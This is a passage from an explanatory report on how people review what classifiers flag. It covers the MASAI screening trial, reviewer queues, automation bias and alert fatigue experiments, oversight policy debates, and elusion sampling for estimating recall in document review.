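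| Votes and similarity of reasons | 0.72 |
| Classifier trained on 200 posts with known human disagreement | 0.73 |

Reading the reasons therefore helped only moderately. Only 41 of the 1,000 posts had similar reasons and matching conclusions, the group that Wawer and Chudziak consider candidates for automated decisions. They also acknowledge that all five copies share one model's blind spots. Because the test measured whether people disagreed, it could miss posts that people agree about but every copy gets wrong.

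*When Models Disagree* (2026) used four models to interpret public comments, then showed each model the others' answers so it could revise its own. The method directs people to the comments on which the models still differ. To test it, a person labelled 40 comments without seeing the models' answers. The sample deliberately included comments on which the models had agreed, which are the only ones where a person could catch an error that all four models shared.

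### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on routing comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that used a classifier to determine how many radiologists read each scan. European guidelines recommend two. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard two readers without AI.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The developers had set the scale so that each score covered about a tenth of examinations, so a score of 10 meant the riskiest tenth, not a particular probability of cancer. In earlier studies of past scans, that tenth contained 87% to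 90% of the cancers found at screening.

Besides routing the scans, the software showed radiologists the risk score for each one. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images unaided and then looked at marks the software had placed on suspicious areas. They were instructed to recall women in the riskiest 1% for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone.

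*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the main result, which concerned interval cancers. These are cancers that screening doesn't find and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years.

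| | AI-supported | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears. Radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers, with almost no change in the number of false alarms.

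MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI-supported screening would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its target. It did not show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes no difference and a moderate increase. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news article credited to *The Lancet*, reports the 12% as an established reduction.

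The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is hard to interpret, because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that the control group's next screening will find, and others may be cancers that would never have harmed anyone (overdiagnosis). Part of the difference may also be due to chance. Lång and colleagues had listed overdiagnosis as a possible side effect to assess.

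A radiologist still read every scan. In a statement that ecancer reproduced, Gommers said that the method requires at least one radiologist and that the study doesn't support replacing healthcare professionals with AI. The classifier removed only the second reader from about nine scans in ten, so the trial can't show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk scans. Even when a scan with cancer scored 2, a radiologist read it, but could see the low score. Keeping one reader also means that a programme that starts with two can cut its reading by at most half, whereas reviewing only the flagged messages in the invented stream cuts reading by 98%.

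The evidence for leaving scans unread is weaker. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*, a review, cites a study of past scans in which removing the lowest-risk ones would have cut the work by 17% and excluded 1% of the examinations with cancer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that compared readers on the same scans. AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). This result is encouraging, but radiologists also read the scans, so the trial didn't test a programme that runs without them.

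MASAI also can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of the marks and scores, which may account for much of the extra detection. It tested one AI system on one type of mammography machine in one country, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

### When flags arrive faster than reviewers can read them

Screening programmes know roughly how many women they will invite, but other organisations have less control over their workload. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer. A reviewer who checked one post a second without stopping would need 46 days to get through a month's share.

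Facebook sends only a fraction of its posts to human reviewers, and handles those posts much as a call centre handles calls. According to *QUEST* (2021), a paper on the company's simulation of its review system, each queue holds similar jobs, such as reviewing possible hate speech in one market. Managers have to forecast staffing and divide reviewers' time between enforcing the rules and labelling examples to train the classifiers.

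Suppose a million messages arrive every week in the invented stream and nine reviewers each work 40 hours a week. Together they have 360 hours, and reviewing the flagged messages takes 349. If the number of flags rises by 10%, review takes 384 hours and the backlog grows by about 1,400 messages a week. After a year, a newly flagged message waits more than three weeks for review.

Queues also form when reviewers have enough time on average, because messages arrive unevenly and some take longer to read. For a single reviewer with random arrivals and reading times, a standard formula gives

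average number waiting = *u*² ÷ (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of her time that she spends reading. At 80%, about 3 messages are waiting. At 95% there are 18, and at 99% there are 98. Spare capacity that looks wasteful on a budget keeps the queue short.

The harm from a backlog depends on whether moderators are in the loop, where harmful posts stay visible until someone reviews them, or on the loop, where the system removes posts before anyone has looked at them. Reviewers may also respond to a backlog by reading faster. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

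An organisation can raise the threshold. Suppose a stricter setting flags 90% of the relevant messages and 1% of the others. The pile falls from 20,930 messages to 10,890, which saves 167 hours of reading, but the classifier misses another 50 relevant messages. If each miss counts as a loss of 200 minutes, the extra misses lose almost exactly as much time as the change saves, because about one in 200 of the messages removed from the pile was relevant. If each miss counts as a loss of 2,000 minutes, the change loses about ten times as much time as it saves.

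Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that changes with the review queue. Their system sends a post for review when the expected harm of relying on the classifier exceeds an estimate of the delay the review would cause, based on how many similar posts are already waiting. Reviewers therefore see only the posts with the most at stake when the queue is long, and a wider range when it is short. In their simulations, this worked substantially better than rules that ignored the queue, although they assumed reviewers always judge correctly.

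Hiring preserves recall but may not keep up for long. A tenth reviewer would bring capacity to 400 hours. If flags grew by 30% a year, ten people would be overloaded in about six months. Naito calculates that at this growth rate, doubling capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years, since

delay in years = ln(increase in capacity) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

Halving the pile with a stricter threshold delays an overload by the same 2.6 years. Slowing the pile's growth has a more lasting effect. If the pile grew by 15% a year, the time left before an overload would nearly double, and if it stopped growing, there would be no overload. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much material enters review, using features that software can count, such as the number of pages or claims in a patent application. His model is theoretical and its inputs are assumptions. It applies where anyone can submit material,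 and he excludes hospitals with a fixed staff and caseload, where hiring may be enough.

Limiting how much material comes in also harms some people. A platform can restrict how many posts each account makes, which slows spammers but also someone reporting from a protest. The recall investigator can collect messages from fewer departments or fewer months, but if she leaves out the warehouse, nobody will score or read the message about the new date labels.

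## How people review what the classifier flags

A reviewer has about a minute to decide whether a flagged message is relevant. The message might read, "Same batch as before, so I'd keep it off the line." At the top of her screen are a score of 31% and the highlighted words "same batch". Below are the message and buttons marked "confirm" and "dismiss". She can open the rest of the conversation, but the test report attached to it is in another system. Her click changes only the label on this message, not the threshold, the definition of relevance or the labels on similar messages.

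Real review screens differ in what reviewers see first and what they have to do. In *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*, McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis tested software for checking British government documents before public release. A panel above each document showed a predicted label ("sensitive" or "not sensitive") and a confidence score. Reviewers chose their own label, wrote a short comment and highlighted any sensitive text.

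In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) gave radiologists brain scans on which software had marked possible aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. They told the radiologists to look at the marks first and then the unmarked images. The radiologists could also rebuild the images in three dimensions and ask for the patient's age. They averaged 136 seconds per scan with the marks and 179 without.

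### What review does to the flagged pile

Assume that the reviewers in the invented stream confirm 90% of the relevant messages they see and 5% of the irrelevant ones.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 855 | 999 | 1,854 |
| Dismissed | 95 | 18,981 | 19,076 |
| Total flagged | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |

Human review of every flagged message raises precision from 4.5% to about 46% and lowers recall from 95% to 85.5%. More than half of the messages that reviewers confirm are still irrelevant.

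These reviewers decide 94.8% of the flagged messages correctly. Someone who dismissed every message without reading it would decide 95.5% correctly, because that is the share of flags that are false. A manager who judged reviewers by overall accuracy would therefore rate that person higher. The organisation needs to measure separately the share of relevant messages and the share of irrelevant messages that each reviewer confirms.

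Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not point out. If automation bias led the reviewers to confirm 10% of the irrelevant messages instead of 5%, they would make 1,998 wrong confirmations and precision would fall to 30%. Alert fatigue is the opposite tendency, to dismiss alerts too readily after seeing many false ones. If the reviewers confirmed only 70% of the relevant messages, recall would fall to 66.5%.

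Alert fatigue is hard to train away because it is partly reasonable. A reviewer who spends a minute on each flagged message sees a relevant one about every 22 minutes, so she is usually right to expect the next flag to be false. Suppose she finds a phrase that is ten times as common in relevant flagged messages as in irrelevant ones. The odds that the message is relevant rise from about 1:21 to 10:21, which is still less than a one-in-three chance. If she confirms only messages that are more likely than not to be relevant, she will dismiss this one. But under the weights used for routing, a miss counts as 200 minutes and a false alarm as 10, so she should confirm any message with more than a 4.8% chance of being relevant. Reviewers can't work out this threshold from the screen, so someone has to tell them what it is.

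People may also distrust a machine before it has sent them any false alerts. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. People may gain little even from an accurate model. In a trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have rejected its correct answers, or their prompts may have produced worse ones.

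### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the advice is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to assign breast scans to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each scan came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system but was simulated by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

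| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, the inexperienced radiologists got between two and three of the 12 scans right, and the very experienced ones got between five and six. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced group was significantly more likely than the others to follow it.

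The fall of 60 percentage points in accuracy is too large to dismiss, but it probably overstates the effect of the advice. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not compare these results with unaided reading, so the radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 scans anyway. The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave them a reason to trust the system. And a wrong category doesn't always mean wrong treatment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which describes a similar simulation with trainee doctors, groups categories 1 and 2, and categories 4 and 5, because of what they imply for the patient's care.

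An eye-tracking study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham compared reading with and without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 breast scans without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool missed 14 of the cancers. The readers detected a median of 71% of those 14 without the tool and 39% with it. They also looked at the images slightly less intently when using the tool.

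On 14 scans without cancer that the tool had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% when they used the tool, whereas automation bias would predict a fall. In one example, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm when working alone, but only two did after seeing the tool's marks, which carried scores of 10% and 35%. The low scores may have reassured them. If readers became less willing to raise an alarm unless the tool gave a high score, they would miss more of the cancers it missed and also raise fewer false alarms. The design can't rule out other explanations, because the readers always used the tool in the second round. The researchers also chose an unusually difficult set, in which the tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 scans.

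Kim and colleagues found that false marks could mislead people, but mainly beginners. Their nine readers were three trainees, three qualified radiologists and three specialists in brain imaging. Each examined 20 scans twice, with and without AI marks, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark. The trainees rated the falsely marked places "certainly" free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 judgements without the marks, but in only 7 with them. For the radiologists the number fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance, and for the specialists it stayed at 19.

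The trainees also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of these false findings, compared with 9 when they worked alone. But the marks helped them find real aneurysms, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though this change was not statistically significant. A hospital might accept that trade-off, depending on what the extra scans cost and how worried the patients would be. Every scan had at least one mark, so the study can't show what readers do when the software marks nothing.

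### A wrong mark from a machine or from a colleague

In a third design, the second reader doesn't always know whether the first was a person. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used scans from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI product each made a first reading. Four other radiologists then read every case with a first reader's marks on the screen, and could accept them, reject them or add their own. The researchers randomly decided whether the marks came from the AI or a radiologist, and whether to tell the second reader which. All the marks were plain boxes, to hide their origin. The research team included someone from Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

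The final decision was correct for 80.8% of breasts when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. But the second readers were more sceptical of the AI. After adjusting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first, mainly because second readers rejected its false marks.

The researchers set the AI's threshold so that it would find about as many cancers as the radiologists. At that setting, it initially flagged nearly twice as many healthy breasts as they did.

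| Per 100 breasts without cancer | AI first | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged by the first reader | 28.5 | 15.5 |
| Wrongly flagged after the second reading | 20.5 | 16.4 |

The second readers removed many of the AI's false alarms but still left more than a radiologist would have produced. Their scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 correct AI marks on cancers, while they dismissed no correct marks from a colleague. The researchers suggest that false alerts may have overloaded the second readers, that some of the tumours were subtle, and that some boxes were the wrong size to draw attention.

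These findings are consistent with those of Dratsch and colleagues because the two experiments made different comparisons. Suppose a radiologist accepts 40% of an AI's wrong marks and 60% of a colleague's. She trusts both too much, but the AI less than the colleague. An experiment that compares right and wrong advice from the AI will show automation bias, while one that compares the AI with the colleague will show more scepticism towards the AI.

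Readers' prior knowledge of the system probably mattered too. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues showed five correct examples to build trust. Sossavi and colleagues gave their second readers a summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures. The kind of error also matters. A reader can inspect and reject a false mark, but a cancer the software misses has no mark to inspect, which may be why such misses caused the largest harm in the Nottingham study.

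Across both kinds of first reading, the second readers rejected 49% of the false alarms and kept 96% of the correct flags. At those rates, reviewers would wrongly confirm about 10,200 flags in the invented stream, and precision would be about 8%. Many irrelevant messages are surely easier to recognise than a harmless spot on a breast scan. The second readers rejected 63% of the AI's false marks on large harmless calcium deposits, which are easy to recognise, but only 21% of those on harmless masses. The assumed 5% is therefore plausible only if most false flags are obvious.

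### What an extract leaves out

Reviewers often see only part of an item. Butcher and colleagues built a tool called ELICIT that shows people extracts from long documents. They tested it on the remarks judges make when sentencing murderers, which ran from 500 to 14,000 words. For each question, such as whether the victim was vulnerable, several algorithms search for a relevant passage and suggest an answer. The user reads the passage and chooses an answer, and can open a window to see more of the surrounding text.

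Reading a case this way took 102 seconds on average, however long the document was. For documents of 4,000 words or more, that was about a tenth of the time needed to read them in full. The tool also spared users much of the violent material. An author with experience annotating online grooming found the chats just as unpleasant when using ELICIT but was relieved to spend less time with them.

Nearly all the answers users confirmed were right, but the tool often failed to show the passage they needed. Users can't notice that a passage is missing if nothing on the screen suggests it exists. They found 56% of the information in the sentencing remarks when the tool showed one passage per algorithm and 78% when it showed up to three, though the time rose to 227 seconds.

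Users made only five mistakes in 260 answers, and all five came from contradictions within the text the tool had retrieved. In one case, the user answered "not premeditated" after reading that the judge could not find "a lack of premeditation" that would count in the defendant's favour. The extract left out the other half of the sentence, in which the judge also declined to find enough planning to count against the defendant. Users could open a window with more text, but readers who think they have understood an extract have no reason to do so. The results may also overstate how well the tool works, since its users had written the paper and knew how the tool worked and what it tended to miss.

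A predicted label can change a judgement even when the reviewer sees the entire document. McDonald and colleagues gave eight people with a background in politics or international relations three batches of 20 documents each, one with no predictions, one with medium-quality predictions and one with perfect predictions. The researchers treated an expert's earlier decision on each document as correct. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sensitive documents and the share of non-sensitive documents that a person labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

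| Predictions shown | Classifier's balanced accuracy | Reviewers' balanced accuracy | Reading speed, words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 | 151 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.69 | 260 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.80 | 244 |

The predictions helped the reviewers, who did no better than chance without them. At the measured speeds, a 500-word document took about 3.3 minutes without predictions and 1.9 minutes with the medium predictions.

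The same figures are discouraging if reviewers are meant to catch a classifier's errors. With the medium classifier, people and software together scored no better than the software alone. With the perfect one, reviewers overruled enough correct predictions to lower the score by a fifth. Experts might do better, but they might also dispute some of the "correct" answers, since expert reviewers in an earlier study agreed with each other only moderately. Novices who can't judge a document on their own, however, are unlikely to know when to overrule a prediction about it.

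### Changing what reviewers see, and when

One possible remedy for automation bias is to have people judge an item before they see the machine's answer. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, note that radiologists in the MASAI breast screening trial worked in this order, but the trial didn't compare it with the reverse. Kim and colleagues didn't either, as all their readers looked at the marks first. The best argument for judging first is that it leaves a record of the reviewer's initial answer, so the organisation can count how often she changes from right to wrong after seeing the classifier's.

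Judging first also saves less time, because the reviewer has to search the item without help. In the invented stream, hiding the score wouldn't hide the classifier's answer, because every message in the queue was flagged. To keep reviewers from knowing the answer, the organisation would have to mix in unflagged messages, and adding one for every flagged message would double the reading time from 349 hours to about 698.

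Showing the system's uncertainty is a gentler option, which Dratsch suggests in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The evidence for it is weak. When McDonald and colleagues displayed confidence scores, reviewers tended to agree more with confident predictions, but the differences between individual confidence levels were not statistically significant. They found no clear effect on accuracy. The researchers had invented the scores, so reviewers could not learn whether a high score deserved more trust.

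Reviewers can misread scores when relevant items are rare. Under the routing costs used earlier, a message with a 2% chance of being relevant is worth a minute's reading, but a reviewer who sees "2%" on the screen may dismiss it unread. Showing the same score as "four times the level at which we start reading" might encourage her to look. This wording would need testing, and it wouldn't help when the classifier is confidently wrong.

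Telling reviewers that advice comes from a machine has had mixed results. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, second readers corrected 19.1% of cases when they knew who had made the first reading, and 13.6% when they didn't. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which a language model's errors still misled doctors who had training in AI. Specific warnings, such as "this system often mistakes harmless calcium deposits for cancer", seem more useful than general ones, though none of these studies compared the two.

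Dratsch also proposes making reviewers feel accountable for their decisions. That could make them more careful, but it could also push them towards agreeing with the machine. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because of the legal risk if it turned out to be real. A reviewer who overrules a correct flag leaves a written record of her mistake, while one who confirms a false flag can point to the system's output in her defence. To encourage independent judgement, an organisation would have to accept well-reasoned dismissals even when they prove wrong.

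### Context, time and rest

Giving reviewers the full item helps with missing context but doesn't eliminate automation bias. McDonald's reviewers had the whole document, and Kim's trainees had the original scans. A better rule might require some reviewers to open the full item, instead of leaving the choice to people who don't know what they are missing. If reading the conversation and attachments took three extra minutes for one in five flagged messages, the invented team would need another 209 hours. The team could limit this extra reading to messages that refer to something off the screen, such as "see page 6".

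McDonald and colleagues also made it harder for reviewers to agree with the classifier without reading the document. Their instructions required reviewers to find and highlight the sensitive text before accepting a "sensitive" prediction. A reviewer could still highlight one passage and move on. Reviewers could also accept a "not sensitive" prediction without reading, since there was no text to highlight.

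Time limits are harder to defend. Reviewers in McDonald's study read about 95 words a minute faster when they agreed with the prediction than when they disagreed. This may be partly because people agree with the prediction more often on easy documents. But if disagreeing takes longer, a strict maximum time per item will discourage it, and so will a target like the 72 seconds per decision implied by the US Army's ambition for targeting. A minimum time might stop reviewers from clicking through the queue, but they could still wait without reading.

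A reviewer who works quickly may still be careful. In the aneurysm study, the more experienced readers were both faster and more accurate. An organisation could limit how many items each reviewer handles in a shift and let her decide how to divide the time, so she could spend ten seconds on an obvious newsletter and five minutes on the message about the batch.

None of these experiments tested rotation between tasks. The argument for it rests on more general evidence, cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy workloads. One of ELICIT's authors found reading court material in full mentally draining and thought this limited how much they could label in one sitting. Moving to a queue with more relevant items might also weaken a reviewer's expectation that every flag is false. But the reviewer's replacement would have to learn the case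 again, including why a message about Harlow might matter. Frequent breaks, which McDonald and colleagues recommended to their reviewers, avoid that loss of knowledge.

### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer can help more than any change to the screen, as long as her errors are independent of the first reviewer's. The table uses the same 90% and 5% rates for everyone.

| Rule for confirming a message | Correct confirmations | Wrong confirmations | Precision | Recall | Hours |
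|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer confirms | 855 | 999 | 46% | 85.5% | 349 |
| Either of two confirms | 941 | 1,948 | 33% | 94% | 667 |
| Both of two confirm | 770 | 50 | 94% | 77% | 380 |
| Two review, a third settles disagreements | 923 | 145 | 86% | 92% | 732 |

Requiring both reviewers to confirm a flag adds only 31 hours of work because the second reads just the 1,854 messages that the first confirmed. The rule cuts wrong confirmations by 95%. It also loses 85 relevant messages, so it suits cases where acting on a false flag would seriously harm someone. The third-reviewer rule improves both precision and recall but takes more than twice as long as a single review.

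These gains shrink if the reviewers make the same mistakes, which they probably will if they see the same extract. A second reviewer who knows the first one's answer isn't independent either. Sossavi and colleagues deliberately showed the first reading to the second reader, and when both were radiologists, they agreed on 93% of breasts. Of the 52 cancers that people or the AI missed in first readings, the second readers found only 20.

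The second reviewer should see the item without the first reviewer's decision, so that her judgment stays independent. She would also need some messages the first reviewer dismissed in her queue, or she would know that a colleague had confirmed everything in it. The two reviewers would be less likely to make the same mistakes if she read a different part of the file, such as the full conversation instead of the highlighted sentence.

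### Green's objection to oversight rules

Governments often respond to doubts about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and can blame that official when a decision goes wrong. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case.

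McDonald and colleagues' results fit the first part of his argument. An agency that described those eight reviewers as a safeguard against the medium classifier's errors would have promised a benefit that their average score didn't show.

But people do sometimes correct machines. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, the AI alone was correct for 74.0% of breasts, and second readers raised that to 80.8%. Green could fairly answer that these readers were radiologists with the full images and a description of the AI's weaknesses, while many officials have neither the training nor the time. His argument is strongest against rules that require a person to be present without addressing the conditions in which that person works.

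Another reply is to make the rules stricter. A law could adopt Baum and Laux's definition of oversight, which excludes someone who approves everything unread. That would make it harder for an agency to use token review as a defense. The law would also need a way to check whether reviewers could actually intervene, which is close to Green's demand for evidence.

A defender of oversight might also say that it has purposes besides accuracy. A person who has read the file can explain a decision to someone it affects and can stop a plainly wrong action in an unusual case, even if she doesn't improve average accuracy. That is a good reason to involve a person, but only if she has seen enough to explain the decision, because a reviewer who has read just a score and one highlighted phrase can only repeat them.

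Green's proposal is difficult in practice because reviewers may behave differently in a test than in live work. Sossavi and colleagues warn against treating the correction rates in their sample as estimates for ordinary screening, because cancer was common in the sample and readers who expect to find cancer may be more alert. Similarly, an agency's reviewers could get excellent results on a test batch in which half the messages were relevant, yet do much worse in a live queue with one relevant message in 22. The agency would therefore have to keep measuring them in the live queue, for example with seeded items.

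## Checking what the classifier passed over

Reviewers who work through the 20,930 flagged messages see every false alarm but none of the 50 relevant messages that the classifier missed. To find those, someone has to look among the 979,070 messages that the classifier did not flag.

People are poor at guessing how much they have missed. Ahmadia and colleagues, in the *Journal of Technology Law & Policy*, describe an experiment that Blair and Maron published in 1985. Experienced lawyers who knew the documents well searched them by keyword and believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but they had found only about 20%.

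### What a random sample can show

The usual check is an elusion sample, in which someone reads unflagged messages chosen at random. The true elusion rate is about 0.0051%, so the chance that a sample of 3,000 contains no relevant message is

(1 − 0.000051)^3,000 ≈ 0.86

About 86% of the time, then, the reader finds nothing. The team doesn't know the true rate, so it asks how high the rate could be without making that result surprising. By convention it looks for the rate, *q*, at which a sample of *n* messages would still come up empty 5% of the time:

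(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is very close to −*q*, so

*q* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a random sample of 3,000 passed-over messages contains no relevant ones, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the share that are relevant, at 95% confidence. The classifier could therefore have missed up to about 979 of the 979,070 messages it passed over. If it found 950 and missed 979, its recall is 950 ÷ 1,929, or about 49%. After 50 hours of reading, the team still can't tell whether the classifier finds 95% of the relevant messages or only half.

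The sample is no better as an estimate, because each relevant message it contains stands for about 326 in the whole pile.

| Relevant messages in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 13% | 326 | 74% |
| 2 | 1% | 653 | 59% |

None of these results is close to the true 95%. To rule out a recall below 90%, the team would have to read about 27,800 unflagged messages and find no relevant ones. That would take 463 hours, longer than reading the whole flagged pile. A sample that large would probably include a relevant message, and the team would then have to read still more.

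The difficulty arises because relevant messages are rare. If one message in ten were relevant and the classifier performed just as well, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 17 missed messages and put recall between roughly 92% and 97%. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that when few documents are relevant, a small elusion rate can still mean that a large share of the relevant ones are in the discard pile.

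### Reading more where misses are likely

A team can improve its estimate by reading more of the messages that the classifier nearly flagged. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed messages are among the 20,000 that scored just below the threshold. The team reads 2,000 of those and 1,000 of the remaining 959,070. It expects to find four relevant messages in the first group, each representing ten, and will almost certainly find none in the second. Its estimate is then 40 misses, which puts recall at 96%.

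Someone who forgot the weights and treated the 3,000 messages as one random sample would wrongly estimate about 1,300 misses from four finds.

This design relies on the classifier's scores to locate the misses. With only 1,000 messages read from the low-scoring group, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% relevant, or about 2,900 misses, three times the earlier bound. The messages about "the clip" could easily be in that group, because the classifier rated them irrelevant with high confidence. Sampling near the threshold gives a good estimate of the misses there but a poor one of those with low scores, so a team that worries about unfamiliar wording should reserve much of its reading for the low-scoring group.

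### The dispute over elusion samples

Lawyers disagree about whether an elusion sample is enough to check a document review. The disagreement is mostly about the documents that people did read.

A common way to calculate recall in a TAR 2.0 review is to divide the number of documents that reviewers marked relevant by that number plus the estimated misses in the unread pile. In the invented stream, reviewers marked 1,854 messages relevant, so even a team that knew there were exactly 50 misses would calculate a recall of 1,854 ÷ 1,904, or 97%. The real end-to-end recall is 85.5%, because the formula includes 999 irrelevant messages that reviewers marked relevant and omits 95 relevant ones that they dismissed.

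ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for a professional association of e-discovery specialists, recommends sampling three groups instead of one and gives this hypothetical example:

| | Marked relevant | Marked not relevant | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
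| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

The elusion sample alone gives a recall of 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. All three samples together give 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%. The example assumes very bad reviewers, since 40% of the documents they rejected were relevant. The gap would be smaller with better reviewers, but a team can't tell from an elusion sample how good its reviewers are. The same problem arose in practice in the Redgrave study, where an elusion sample gave a recall of 100% and a sample of the whole collection gave 64%.

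The most cited evidence comes from an Irish lawsuit in which the administrators of a collapsed insurer sued its former auditors for about $1 billion. Grossman, Cormack and three colleagues from the accounting firm Grant Thornton Ireland compared Grossman and Cormack's review tool with one from an unnamed leading provider on the same documents. *Three New TAR Articles from Grossman, Cormack & Grant Thornton Ireland* (Austin, 2024) reproduces the abstract, which reports that Grossman and Cormack's tool and method did better on recall, precision, effort and cost per relevant document. According to ACEDS, the comparison used 169,000 documents from a collection of more than 300 million.

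*Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues), a companion paper by the same team, gives recall figures from the project. Barristers reviewed documents in ten broad categories, and the team estimated recall in more than one way for six of those categories. In the table, "wider test" means what the team calls a confusion-matrix test.

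| Category | Grossman and Cormack's tool, wider test | Commercial tool, wider test | Commercial tool, elusion sample read by the same reviewers | Commercial tool, elusion sample read by other reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 89% | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 58% | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 77% | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 58% | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 94% | 59% | 91% | 40% |

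The two methods estimated different things. The elusion test assumed the reviewers' decisions were correct and looked for misses only among documents that nobody had read. The wider test also counted relevant documents that reviewers had mislabelled, and it compared each tool's finds with the combined finds of both. The commercial tool therefore scored lower because of documents that only the other tool had found.

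Harbison and colleagues add that reviewers have an incentive, perhaps an unconscious one, to read an elusion sample more strictly than they read documents during the review, because each relevant document in the sample lowers the recall figure. Category 6 had an ambiguous definition, so reviewers could justify rejecting practically everything, and the two elusion tests gave recalls of 98% and 100%. Using different reviewers didn't reliably help. In category 10, the original reviewers' sample gave a recall of 89% and the other reviewers' sample gave 15%.

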